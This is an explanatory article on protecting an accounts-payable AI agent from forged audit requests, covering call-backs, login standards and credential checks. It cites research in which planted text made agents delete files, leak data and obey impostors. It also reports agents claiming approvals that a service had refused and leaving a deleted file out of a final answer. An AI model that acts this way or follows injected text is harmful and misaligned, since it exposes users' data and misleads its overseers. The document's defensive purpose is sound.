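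### The procedure for an agent

For the accounts-payable agent, the call back becomes five steps:

1. **Hold the action.** When the model produces a tool call that would send out the supplier file, the software that runs tool calls stores it without executing it.
2. **Look up the contact.** The software takes the supposed auditor's contact details from the company directory, never from the email, its signature or its attachments. If the directory has no such person, the request fails.
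3. **Send the exact request.** The question goes over a separate channel that requires the auditor to log in. It names the file, the address that would receive it and the stated purpose.
4. **Wait for that account.** Only a reply from the account in the directory counts, and only before a deadline. Silence counts as a refusal.
5. **Log and release.** The software records who confirmed what and when, then runs the stored action unchanged.

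The third step requires the exact request because a real auditor may have emailed the department about something else and would truthfully answer yes to "Did you write to us?" The fifth step prevents a related trick, in which the attacker gets approval for a harmless request and then changes the recipient. Any change to the stored action should restart the procedure.

In the fourth step, the software should check the account's identifier and ignore the display name, which anyone can copy in chat as easily as in email. In *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 experiment with OpenClaw agents, someone got an agent to obey by copying its owner's display name.

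None of the five steps requires a language model. The model could draft the question, but ordinary software can hold the action, read the directory and compare account identifiers. The agent must not have permission to edit the directory. Otherwise, it might accept an email asking it to update the auditor's telephone number, and the later call back would go to the attacker.

### A standard that can carry the question

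A company can use an existing standard for the second channel. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes widely used login standards, completed Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) in 2021. With CIBA, a program can have a login service request a person's approval on that person's own device, even if the person isn't using the program.

In the accounts-payable case, the software around the agent would first authenticate itself to the company's login service, then send that service a direct request with a hint that identifies the auditor, such as an account name. It could also include a short "binding message" for the auditor to read and request a particular expiry time. The login service would return an identifier for the request and send a prompt to the auditor's registered phone, where the auditor would authenticate and then approve or refuse.

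The software can get the result by checking the login service repeatedly (poll), by collecting it after receiving a notice that it is ready (ping), or by receiving it directly (push). An approval produces a signed token that identifies the person who gave it, while a refusal or an expired request produces an error. The auditor's answer never passes through the mailbox where the original request arrived.

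CIBA relies on the software to supply the hint that identifies whom to ask. The software should derive this hint from the directory, because if the model chose it after reading the email, an attacker with any working account at the company could name that account and approve the request. The binding message is meant to be brief, so it may not have room for the file, recipient and purpose. A related standard from 2023, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the software attach these details in a structured form, but they help only if the phone displays them.

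An external auditor usually has no account with the company's login service, so to confirm the auditor's request, the company would need a telephone number or other contact that it recorded when it hired the audit firm.

### How simulated attackers got around a consent rule

A company may still need steps two and four if it tells its agent to get confirmation first, because that instruction can fail. Zhang and Yang (2025) show how in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*. In each of their scenarios, one agent gives sensitive information to a second, the holder, and a third tries to get it from the holder. In one scenario, a lawyer's pen pal asks about a client's alleged crimes. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini and used mock versions of Gmail, Facebook, Messenger and Notion.

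The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve the attacks and defences. It read records of the simulations and rewrote the attacker's instructions over ten rounds, with 30 versions in parallel. It then rewrote the holder's instructions to resist the new attacks, and the researchers repeated the cycle.

Their main measure, leak velocity, takes into account how soon a secret leaks. If the holder reveals an item in its l-th action, the item scores

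1 − log(l) / log(l + 1).

A leak scores 100% if it happens in the first action, 37% in the second and 21% in the third, and an item with no leak scores zero. The percentages below are averages of these scores, not the share of conversations with a leak.

| Attack | Defence | Five scenarios used in the search | 100 other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | General instruction to protect privacy | 3.4% | 31.2% |
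| Invented consent and urgency | General instruction to protect privacy | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| Invented consent and urgency | Rule requiring the person's explicit consent | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Impersonation of the person | Rule requiring the person's explicit consent | 42.2% | 17.6% |
| Impersonation of the person | Strict sequence of states | 7.1% | 2.9% |

The first figure in the third column is low because the researchers chose five scenarios that leaked little at the start. When they used the most successful examples to guide the impersonation attacks for the other 100 scenarios, leak velocity rose from 17.6% to 32.4% against the consent rule and from 2.9% to 4.9% against the sequence of states.

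The consent rule stopped attackers who only claimed that the person had agreed. The attackers then switched to sending a message in that person's name, immediately followed by a request that relied on the supposed consent. They sent both from their own account, so the sender's identity did not match the name in the message. The rule required that person's consent, but the holder still inferred from the text whether that person had given it.

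The last defence handles each request in stages. When a request arrives, the holder ignores any forwarded consent, writes to the person concerned and waits. Only a message from that person's authenticated account can end the wait. Anyone else who writes learns only that the holder is waiting. A second search, run independently from the same starting point, produced a very similar procedure. Further searching found no more effective attack against the defence.

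A general instruction to verify the requester's identity and need for the information was much weaker. Zhang and Yang had a language model write such an instruction without any search. Leak velocity was 1.4% against direct requests but rose to 46.3% once the attackers adapted. The instruction required verification but did not specify what would count as proof. Varonis' agent had a similar rule and still sent credentials to an outsider.

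The sequence of states existed only as text in the holder's instructions, and weaker models did not follow it reliably. Under the impersonation attack, replacing the consent rule with the sequence cut leak velocity from 6.8% to zero for GPT-4.1 and from 17.1% to 2.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For GPT-4.1-nano it fell only from 17.1% to 16.1%, and for Qwen3-32B it rose from 9.4% to 11.6%. Longer reasoning rarely helped, because the models tended to assert at the start that they had consent. These failures are a good reason to keep the state in ordinary software, where a forged message can't end the wait.

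Under the strict procedure, only 31.2% of the holder's actions in harmless chats were helpful, compared with 93.4% under the original instruction. Adding one sentence that told the holder to deal promptly with messages unrelated to sensitive information raised this to 96.2%, and leak velocity under attack stayed low at 5.2%.

However, the simulation never tested a genuine confirmation. The researchers switched off the agent that represented the person concerned once it had handed over the information, so nobody could answer the holder's question and refusing was always correct. The study is good evidence that strictly waiting for confirmation stops forged consent, but it did not test how often a real person would reply in time or approve a fraud by mistake.

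A small trial outside the simulation suggests that the weakness is real. The researchers gave GPT-5.1, working in the ChatGPT Atlas browser, a live Outlook account and tried the impersonation attack five times. The attack succeeded three times, with the agent treating clearly spoofed messages as valid consent.

### Who decides when to check

A second channel protects the supplier file only if something triggers it. Suppose that a share t of frauds triggers the check, and that the second channel stops a share s of those. The share of all frauds that gets through is

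1 − t × s.

In a hypothetical example, confirmation through a second channel stops 95% of the frauds it is applied to. If a fixed rule requires confirmation every time, 5% of frauds pass. If the model instead decides which requests look suspicious enough to confirm, and it confirms 60% of the frauds, the check stops 57% of all frauds and 43% pass.

Improving the second channel does little while the model decides when to use it. In this example, 40% of frauds would get through even with a perfect channel, because the model would not use it for those that looked ordinary. An attacker who rehearses on a copy of the agent could also push the share of frauds it checks below 60%.

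Agents sometimes ask for confirmation without a specific rule telling them to. As the information holder in Zhang and Yang's simulation, with only a general privacy instruction, GPT-4.1 withheld information pending consent in 33.6% of its actions, compared with 21.9% for GPT-4.1-mini and 5.7% for GPT-4.1-nano. These are percentages of actions, not frauds, so they can't replace t in the formula, but they show that voluntary checking depends heavily on the model.

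A fixed rule should depend on the action, not on how the request sounds. The company could require confirmation whenever the agent tries to export supplier bank details, change an account number or send a restricted file to a new address. The software can recognise these actions from the tool call alone, so the check runs whether the email is polite or threatening.

The rule covers only the actions on its list. If it applied only to exports of the whole supplier file, an impostor could ask about one supplier at a time. The company could lower the threshold to a single record, but each extension gives staff more approvals to handle.

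### Five records that agreed

An agent might avoid interrupting people by checking the request against other records. Wei and colleagues had to defeat this kind of check while designing ClawSafety's finance cases. In an early version, an email in the treasurer's name asked the agent to change a bank routing number. The agent compared the new number with five other sources in the workspace, which agreed with one another and contradicted the email, so it flagged the request as likely business email compromise.

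The researchers next planted the false number in a reference file and had the email point to it. The agent noticed that this file disagreed with the rest and rejected the number again. Finally, the researchers put the false number in two sets of meeting notes, an audit trail, a list of payees and a reminder email. The notes presented the change as a routine update that colleagues had discussed weeks earlier. The agent found that all five sources agreed, and it accepted the number.

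The result comes from the design stage and has no success rate. It also assumes a powerful attacker, since an outsider who can only send email can't normally write to an audit trail. ClawSafety's own threat model restricts the attacker to one channel. But an agent could create some of the supporting records itself. If it copied a number from an email into its notes and then into a weekly summary, a later search would find three records that all came from one message.

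Agreement is strong evidence only when different people control the records. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of falsifying any one record. If the attempts are independent, the chance of falsifying all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if a single stolen password gives write access to all five, the chance is still 10%.

To make the comparison useful, the company could keep one record that neither the requester nor the agent can change. For a supplier's account number, the record might hold the details the supplier confirmed when it signed its contract, and two employees would have to approve any later change. The company would also use the telephone number in that record to call back.

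An attacker may also give a reason to disregard a trustworthy record. ClawSafety tested twelve versions of web pages with altered financial data, and none worked, because the agents preferred their local files. But Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced a correct routing number after a fabricated alert said that the existing account was under a sanctions hold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the same tactic. An attacker could use it against a call back by claiming that the auditor's number on file no longer works. The company should confirm that claim through another existing contact before it uses a new number.

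### A verifier that read the same page

Some companies may prefer to have a second agent check requests. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that delegate work to four subagents and decide whose answers to use. In each of its 1,890 tasks, one subagent had a private risky goal and the other three served the user. The study covers 27,826 valid runs across 16 combinations of model and agent software.

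In one run, a user asked for Python advice from a local web page that also contained a planted instruction to delete a file. The first subagent fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the advice. The coordinating agent then assigned verification to a second subagent, which fetched the page again and confirmed the title, headings and topics, but also carried out the planted deletion. The final answer confidently presented the advice and did not mention the missing file.

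Only one subagent in the task had the risky goal, so at least one of these two followed the page without being set up to do so. The verifier worked separately from the first subagent but depended on the same page. It also had permission to delete files, which it did not need for checking a summary.

This was a single traced run, but the wider results also show that extra opinions are not always independent evidence. When the coordinating agent had to consult all four subagents, rather than choosing how many to consult, evidence against the risky answer appeared in 35.2% of the affected tasks, up from 16.2%. Evidence for the risky answer also appeared more often, in 64.5% of tasks, up from 39.0%. The coordinating agent adopted unsafe advice in 33.5% of tasks, down from 63.8%, yet the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by only about five percentage points. A language model scored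 the runs, and its scores agreed fairly well, but not perfectly, with those of human experts.

The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when contradicting evidence led to a correction before the first action, and in 56.5% when the correction came afterwards. This supports holding the supplier file until confirmation arrives, since an email can't be recalled by checking the request later.

The source of the correction may also matter. After a correction from a subagent in the same model family, the coordinating agent still preferred the risky answer in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% when the correction came from another family. The order of consultation may explain part of this difference, because the risky subagent was consulted first much more often in the same-family cases (61.2% against 23.6%). A different model could avoid some shared blind spots, but its different training would help little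 if it read the same forged email and had no other evidence.

Mao and colleagues also tested a forced check, in which their software blocked every change to the workspace until the subagent had completed a read-only inspection. With Minimax-M3 as the coordinating model, the check barely changed the score for harm at the end of the task, measured on a scale of 0 to 100. The score went from 17.6 to 17.3 in one agent framework, from 20.6 to 21.6 in another and from 16.7 to 17.7 in the third. In terms of the earlier formula, the check raised t, but s stayed low because the subagent could satisfy the check by looking at evidence the attacker had already influenced.

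A verifying agent would be more independent if it never saw the email. It could receive only the file name, the recipient's address and the claimed requester, and compare them with records that the email's author can't alter. It should not be able to send the file or change anything. The confirmation request also needs to reach a person, because an auditor's agent that reads messages and answers routine questions might approve it after reading the same persuasive explanation. A prompt on the auditor's phone avoids this, as long as the auditor's agent can't answer it.

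### A call the attacker arranged

A live conversation can mislead people too. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message in the name of the chief financial officer about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but the fraudsters then invited the employee to a video conference with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, the fraudsters had fabricated all of them from existing recordings. The employee made 15 transfers, worth about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), and discovered the fraud after contacting head office.

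The fraudsters had opened both the text exchange and the video call, so the call only looked like a second channel. The employee later contacted head office through an existing connection, and this independent check exposed the fraud, but only after the money had gone. If the employee had left the video call and phoned the chief financial officer at the number in the company directory, the quality of the fake video would not have mattered.

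In July 2024, Bloomberg reported, a Ferrari executive took a call from someone who imitated the voice of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and discussed a confidential deal. The executive asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The question worked because the executive already knew the answer and an outsider was unlikely to. The models that Abbas and Xu asked to verify a developer had no such private knowledge. An accounts-payable agent might find a suitable question in old correspondence, but an attacker who had read the same mailbox could answer it.

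A login prompt is safer than a voice call here because nobody has to recognise a face or voice. It still works only if the attacker does not control the auditor's device or login. In Barracuda's simulated attack, the intruder used the chief executive's real mailbox to redirect a payment. A call to the chief executive's telephone would probably have exposed the fraud, but a message in the company's chat application might not have, because one stolen password often opens both chat and email.

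If the attacker controls the second channel in 10% of frauds, and the channel stops 95% of the rest, it stops 85.5% of frauds overall. The other 14.5% pass even with a fixed rule, nearly three times the 5% in the earlier calculation. A company can make it harder for an attacker to control both channels by sending the prompt to a registered device that the email password does not unlock, and by requiring more than that password to register a new device.

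### A truthful yes from the wrong person

Even if the right auditor confirms a request through a secure channel, the auditor may not be authorised to have the file. An auditor assigned only to travel expenses who asked for an unrelated file would truthfully confirm the request.

One of the runs that Mao and colleagues traced shows a similar gap. A subagent added a rule to an agent's memory file that waived permission checks for certain system directories. A second subagent then verified the rule's wording and location but did not assess what the rule would allow, so the dangerous rule stayed in force.

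For the supplier file, the company could also ask the finance manager responsible for the data whether this auditor may receive these records for this purpose. The manager would need access to the approved audit plan, because the auditor's own explanation is part of what the manager is checking. If the plan already lists who may have the file and for which test, software could check the list and refer only exceptions to the manager.

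## The view that authority should come from an authenticated session

Once an audit plan lists who may have which file, a company no longer needs to rely on emails for permission. On this view, only a credential from a system outside the model can grant permission, however official a message sounds. The agent can still learn from an email what someone wants, but its tools act only within the credential's limits.

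In this approach, called session-scoped authentication, a credential proves identity and permission for one session and one stated task, and then expires. A session begins when a person logs in and ends when the task is finished or at a fixed time, whichever comes first.

### The same impostor in a new channel

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong without such a credential. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a chat service. In the eighth published case, a researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris.

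The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord gives each account a user ID that stays the same when the display name changes. Ash detected that the ID didn't match the name and refused.

Next, the researcher opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or to its warnings about this person. It accepted the researcher as its owner based only on the display name and the tone of the messages. It then followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past conversations. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access. In a later test, another researcher posed as Chris in the same way and got Ash to email a defamatory warning about someone to its contacts.

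Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one of them found this gap. The case therefore shows that such impersonation can succeed, but not how often it would.

Ash was right to start the new channel without permissions from the old one, because permission should end with the session. But the new channel also lacked a verified identity, and Ash relied on a display name instead. A login service should verify the person's identity at the start of every session, and the session should carry no authority until then. A company can also use ordinary software to keep a list of blocked accounts by user ID, so that a block in one channel applies in all of them.

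Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions. This might have stopped the attack on Discord, but the model would still have to compare the IDs itself, and some channels have no stable ID. They conclude that agents remain open to such attacks as long as they accept the identity a person presents without cryptographic or multi-factor proof.

### A credential for the supplier file

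Suppose an internal auditor needs supplier bank details for a test of third-quarter payments. The auditor logs in to the company's audit portal from a registered device and selects the test. The portal looks up the test in the approved audit plan, which lists the data it requires and who may receive them. If the plan allows the request, the login service issues a credential with a cryptographic signature that any later alteration would invalidate.

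The portal then starts an agent session for this task alone. It gives the credential to the software that runs the agent's tool calls and keeps it out of the context window, so no email can persuade the model to reveal it. With invented values, the credential might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | What the export tool checks |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Account 20417, internal audit | The account is still active |
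| Agent | Accounts-payable agent, acting for account 20417 | The call comes from this agent |
| Database | Supplier master file | The call concerns this database |
| Columns | Supplier name, bank account number, date of last change | The call asks for no other column |
| Audit reference | Third-quarter payments, test 14 | The test is still open in the audit plan |
| Recipient | The audit team's restricted folder | The file will go to this folder |
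| Expiry | 30 minutes after issue | The deadline has not passed |
| Session identifier | A long random number | The call comes from the same session |

The export tool makes these comparisons in ordinary code. It acts as a reference monitor, a check outside the model that every tool call must pass before it runs. For a call c, a credential k and the current time t, the main conditions are

allow(c, k, t) = valid(k) ∧ t < expiry(k) ∧ session(c) = session(k) ∧ columns(c) ⊆ columns(k) ∧ recipient(c) = recipient(k).

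The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊆ means that every column requested in the call is in the permitted set. The rule doesn't include the text of the email. An email can influence c, the call the model produces, but it can't change k.

Suppose the impostor's email arrives while the agent is processing the clerk's mail. The model treats the request as genuine and calls the export tool to send the bank details to the address in the email. The tool rejects the call because the clerk's session contains no audit credential.

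Quoting a real audit reference in the email wouldn't help the impostor, because the tool reads the reference only from the credential. Even if a real auditor had a session open at the same time, the call would fail, because it would come from the clerk's session and name a different recipient.

This also changes how the proof in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* applies. The real and fake emails still look identical to the model, but the export tool now makes the decision. The tool also has the credential, which the impostor can't supply.

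The protection fails if the agent can get the same data another way. The accounts-payable agent already reads bank details to match invoices, and if it can copy them into an email, the impostor doesn't need the export tool. The company could replace this access with a matching tool that takes the account number from an invoice and returns only whether it matches the number on file.

A real auditor who asks by email won't get the file either. The agent can reply with directions to the portal, which will help the auditor but not someone who can't log in.

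### How existing standards carry these fields

A company can build most of this credential from OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user authorise one service to use data held by another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar service that reads a user's itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth, adds an ID token with information about the person who logged in.

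South and colleagues propose three linked tokens for agents. An ID token identifies the user, and an agent-ID token describes the agent and can list its capabilities and limits. A delegation token refers to both and authorises the agent to act for the user, with an expiry time or a way to revoke the token. The user signs the delegation token, so a service that receives it can verify who delegated the task.

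In the audit example, three extensions to OAuth would supply most of the remaining detail.

**Token exchange**, from 2020, lets a program trade one token for another. The portal could present the auditor's and the agent's tokens and receive a new one that names the auditor as the subject and the agent as the actor. The database log could then record both instead of only the agent.

**Rich Authorization Requests** can add details to a CIBA prompt, and here they would also include the columns, audit reference and recipient. A traditional OAuth permission is a short label such as "read suppliers", which would cover every supplier and every purpose.

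**Proof of possession** helps prevent the use of stolen tokens. Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. Under DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), a version from 2023, the agent's software creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the login service puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each call, the software uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the address it is calling and the time. A thief who copies the token but not the private key can't produce that statement.

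These standards only transmit a decision about whether the auditor should have the file. Someone at the company has to make that decision first, and someone has to write it down precisely enough for software to enforce it.

South and colleagues distinguish two ways to limit an agent's authority. Resource scoping lists the data and tools an agent may use, while task scoping lists the jobs it may do. They recommend starting with resources, because a company can list its databases and columns more easily than every possible job. They consider plain-language rules too ambiguous to serve as the only safeguard, but suggest that a model could translate a manager's written instruction into formal rules for the manager to review. The paper is a design proposal and does not measure how often such translations go wrong.

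### The state of the standards in 2026

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside data and software. Its July 28, 2026 revision makes OAuth 2.1 the baseline for protected remote servers, according to the consultancy Sage IT. Each server must check that a token was meant for that server, and the connecting program must check which login service issued it. The supplier database would therefore reject a token meant for the company's calendar.

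Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), is now stable, according to the MCP blog. Without the extension, each employee authorises each connection separately. An MCP page explains that the extension lets a company's IT or security team control access to MCP servers through the company's existing login service. An accounts-payable clerk could then no longer act on an email alone to connect the agent to a new data source.

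These rules establish that an agent may connect to the supplier database, but not whether a particular export belongs to an approved audit. To check that, the company has to supply the audit reference, the permitted columns and the recipient, and its database has to compare each call with them.

The revision also makes the session identifier in the sample credential more important. WorkOS, which sells login software, reported that the release candidate removes sessions from the protocol. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* lists stateless transport among the published changes, so a server handles each request without relying on an earlier connection. A company that wants to tie an export to one login must therefore carry the session identifier in the token or in its own software.

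Agents that keep working after a person has left make it harder to choose an expiry time. The Agentic AI Foundation says this makes refresh tokens and incremental authorisation particularly important. A refresh token lets software obtain a new access token without another login, and incremental authorisation adds permissions as a task needs them. Refresh tokens suit overnight invoice matching, but for the supplier export they would undo much of the benefit of a 30-minute limit unless the auditor had to approve each renewal.

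Work on the identity of agents is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues proposed best practices in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, based on OAuth and existing methods for identifying programs. Their employers include OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, adopted the proposal, and by September a new draft had replaced the July version. Such a draft can still change and is not a standard.

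Reviewing the proposal on the group's mailing list, Bu (2026) suggested separating the component that uses credentials from the part of the agent that plans in natural language. With this separation, the proposal could help against false requests, because the credential component would still enforce its own, narrower policy even if a prompt injection confused the planner. The export tool in the audit example works on the same principle.

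### Fixing permissions before the task begins

No published study appears to have tested session-scoped authentication against fake audit requests. The closest experiments concern other actions. The most relevant, *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026), tested agents that controlled a web browser in which the user was already signed in.

In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a web page about a billing export. An attacker had added a two-sentence note to the page that linked to an access review and described it as a necessary step. The review page belonged to a genuine service and had options to approve or deny an outside program's access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The attacker's note in the guide gave an outside web address where the service would send the account's billing events.

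Hossen ran the tests in June 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. When a harmless note replaced the attacker's, the agents did not request that action in any of 92 runs.

The defence, called the authority envelope gate, fixes a list of permitted actions before the agent reads any page. For an access grant, the list identifies the outside program, the account and the extent of access. For billing events, it contains the destination address. The service compares each request with the list and rejects anything not on it. If the user asks only for a summary, the list is empty.

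| Defence | Unauthorised action completed | Authorised action completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 of 73 | 19 of 19 |
| Written rule | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Authority envelope gate | 0 of 70 | 73 of 73 |

The written rule stated that only the user's task could authorise access and that page text was untrusted. Hossen tested it only on Claude Haiku 4.5 and access grants. The same rule let through only 1 attack in 10 on another version of the pages, which labelled the attacker's text as untrusted and used more familiar wording for the access request. A company that tested its rule on clearly labelled examples could therefore greatly overestimate its protection.

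The gate's perfect score is not very surprising, because no request can match an empty list. The agents still sent the forbidden request in all 70 gated runs, often more than once, for a total of 103 requests. The gate stopped the attack without improving the models' judgement.

A gate that rejected everything would also have stopped every attack, so the 73 authorised runs matter as much as the 70 attacks. Hossen also tested a near miss, in which the user named one account and the page contained a request for access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate rejected each attempt. GPT-5.5 detected the difference and sent no request in eight runs. If the list had contained the outside program but not the account, the gate would have let Claude's requests through. The recipient field in the audit credential has the same function.

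These results also show a weakness in relying on an authenticated session for authority. The simulated service treated every request as coming from the signed-in user, although the user had never chosen the action. A login establishes who opened the session, but an agent working in it can still follow instructions in text written by someone else, so the session needs a stated task as well as a verified user.

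The accounts-payable clerk's morning instruction to deal with the new mail is almost as open-ended as the request to complete any pending setup tasks. It names no file, auditor or recipient, so the matching list for exports would be empty. In Hossen's design, the gate would also reject a legitimate address that appeared only in the guide, and the user would have to repeat the task and include the address. The experiment didn't measure how often users would have to do this.

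A blocked attack can continue through the agent's report to its user. In 49 of the 53 gated runs that involved an access grant, the agent's final answer listed approving the request as a next step. In two others, the agent reported that it had approved access although the service had refused. After a blocked export, an accounts-payable agent might similarly advise the clerk to send the file by hand. The company should show the clerk the tool's refusal directly rather than rely on the agent's summary.

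The experiment was small, with 5 to 10 runs for each combination of model, task and defence. Hossen also ran the service and gave it the correct list directly. The program that derived the list from the user's words recognised only two forms of request, and a version for ordinary language would make mistakes. An outside website would also need a secure way to receive the list and to recognise that an agent was using the session. The accounts-payable case is easier in this respect, because the company runs both the agent and the supplier database.

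### Leong's reference monitor

Leong ran trials of forged authority claims to measure how often models order deletions, and also built a monitor to enforce limits outside the model. One part of the monitor decides which stored records may enter the context window, and the other decides which deletions may run.

Every legitimate record carries a code computed from the record's contents and a secret key. When the agent retrieves a record, the monitor recomputes the code and drops the record if the codes don't match. It also drops records that are too old or already used. For deletions, the monitor requires a token that names a permitted directory. The token stays outside the context window, and the monitor compares it with the path in the model's tool call.

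Leong tested this in October 2026 with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on real files in an isolated environment. The 1,350 trials included 150 ordinary requests to list or archive files. The others were as follows:

| Test | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned record | 750 | The monitor rejected all 750 |
| Validly signed record asks for a deletion, no token issued | 150 | No deletions |
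| Token issued, but the record asks for a deletion outside its directory | 108 | No deletions |
| Token issued, and the record asks for a deletion inside its directory | 42 | Deletion in 31 trials |
| Approved deletion with a token | 150 | Deletion in 120 trials |

The software made the 750 rejections before calling any model, so they don't measure the models' judgement. Leong says the experiment tests whether the checks work as designed, not how well they would withstand an attacker who adapts. Separate tests found one mistake in the checks. A record dated ten minutes in the future passed the age limit because its calculated age was negative. Leong corrected the mistake, which an attacker could have exploited only with the secret key. No one has independently repeated the work.

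The tests outside the permitted directory show how a precise rule can still fail. Some requests named a link inside the directory that pointed to files elsewhere. An earlier version of the check compared only the written path and would have allowed all 34 such attempts. The newer version followed the link first and refused them. A supplier export could have a similar gap if the permitted recipient were a mailing list that forwarded messages outside the company. The export tool would need to check where the file would end up.

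The most important result for the audit case is the 31 deletions in 42 trials. The record had a valid signature and the agent held a valid token, but the instruction in the record came from an attacker. This is still a confused deputy problem, though limited to one directory. Leong's monitor could check who had signed the record and whether the target was in the permitted directory, but not whether anyone with authority wanted the deletion.

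A limit on the models' output length was the main reason the monitor also appeared to block some approved work. With a higher limit, approved deletions succeeded in 144 of 150 trials. Induced deletions also rose, from 31 to 36 of 42, because the models could finish more of their tool calls.

In another experiment, Leong tried a blunter policy that blocked sensitive requests according to the labeled source of the text. The attack success rate fell from 18.5% to zero, but the policy also blocked every harmless sensitive request from a user or a tool. A company with such a policy would block legitimate requests from its own auditors.

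### When the permission is too broad

How much harm an attacker can do by inducing an agent to act depends on which details the credential fixes. Leong's token specified a directory but not a file, so an attacker could choose any target inside it. The audit credential specifies the columns and the recipient, so an attacker who induced the agent to use it would only cause the audit team to receive a file it was already entitled to.

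Changing a supplier's account number is more dangerous. If a credential allowed the agent to update one supplier's bank details without specifying the new number, a planted message could supply the attacker's account number, and the credential would still permit the change. Someone at the company should first confirm the new number with the supplier, and the credential should then include that number.

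Broad permissions can also last too long. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) warns that permissions users grant to agents and their plugins may remain valid across sessions and allow later actions the user did not expect. The paper recommends tying each token to one task, so that permission to read files for one job does not work in the next.

The drawback of narrow permissions is that someone has to define and approve them. If the system asks a person to approve every column and recipient, that person may start to click "approve" without reading. South and colleagues call this prompt fatigue and suggest fixed rules for common cases, with human approval only for unusual or sensitive ones. An audit plan suits this approach because the company approves it once and can use it to authorize many exports.

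The plan also guards against employees exceeding their role. An auditor assigned only to travel expenses could log in and prove their identity, but the portal would find no test in the plan that entitles them to bank details. But if the plan is wrong, every later check will enforce the error.

### When someone else controls the session

An attacker who takes over a real auditor's session may not need to deceive the agent. Wang and colleagues describe an OpenClaw flaw in which a manipulated link could make the agent's control page send its stored access token to an attacker's server. The attacker could then use the token to change the agent's security settings and run privileged operations.

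Proof of possession would make a copied token useless without the private key, but malicious software on the auditor's own device could still use the key to sign requests. A short expiry time limits how long the intruder can act, and the company can require a fresh login before each export. A prompt to the auditor's phone, for example through CIBA, would give the real auditor a chance to notice the intrusion.

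Attackers can misuse old approvals as well as stolen tokens. Wang and colleagues point out that a copied approval can pass an authenticity check because it originally came from the right person. The export tool should therefore accept each approval only once, within a short time, and only for the session that requested it. Leong's monitor rejected all the expired and reused records in its test, which supports this safeguard. However, an attacker who controls a live session could still request a fresh approval.

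A hijacked mailbox is less useful to an attacker under this design than in the earlier fraud. The intruder could send an authenticated email in the auditor's name, but the email would not open an audit session, which requires a separate login. This protection fails if the same stolen password opens both the mailbox and the portal, because the intruder can then obtain a genuine credential.

Even then, the credential limits the damage. An intruder in the sample session could export only three columns, and only to the audit team's restricted folder, so they would also need access to that folder to get the data out. With a token that gave general permission to read and email supplier records, the intruder could email the data out without that access.

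### Text that outlives the session

Ending a session cancels its permissions but does not remove what the agent has written to memory. In another case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for running a Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, and the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher later added special days when the agent should behave in certain ways and a list of supposedly banned users. Ash removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down.

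Financial tasks are vulnerable in the same way. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation in which OpenClaw agents stored false refund preferences in long-term memory. A later request that looked harmless led to unauthorised refunds in bulk. In the same evaluation, attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time on average, but 64% to 74% of the time once the attacker had corrupted the agent's stored knowledge, identity or capabilities.

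An impostor could leave a note in an agent's memory that an auditor has standing approval to receive bank details. With session-scoped authentication, that note alone doesn't give the agent access to the export tool. It could still affect what the agent does inside a real session, where a valid credential already exists. It could also mislead the clerk if the agent repeats the claim in a summary.

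Signing memory records would stop an outsider from inserting a note directly, but it would not catch a note the agent wrote itself after reading the impostor's email, because the company's own software would sign that note. In a further test by Leong with validly signed records of this kind, four models attempted the requested action in 62% to 100% of trials.

A company can reduce this risk by starting each audit export with an empty memory, since the task needs the credential and the database but not the agent's notes on past correspondence. Longer jobs may need memory. For those, the software could store the original sender with each note and never save "verified" or "approved" as a fact for later sessions, so the login service would have to establish verification and approval again.

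### Auditors without a company account

The company could create guest accounts for external auditors when it hires their firm and close them when the work ends. An employee would have to confirm each auditor's identity through the firm's known contacts, since a fraudster could otherwise get a guest account by posing as an auditor over email.

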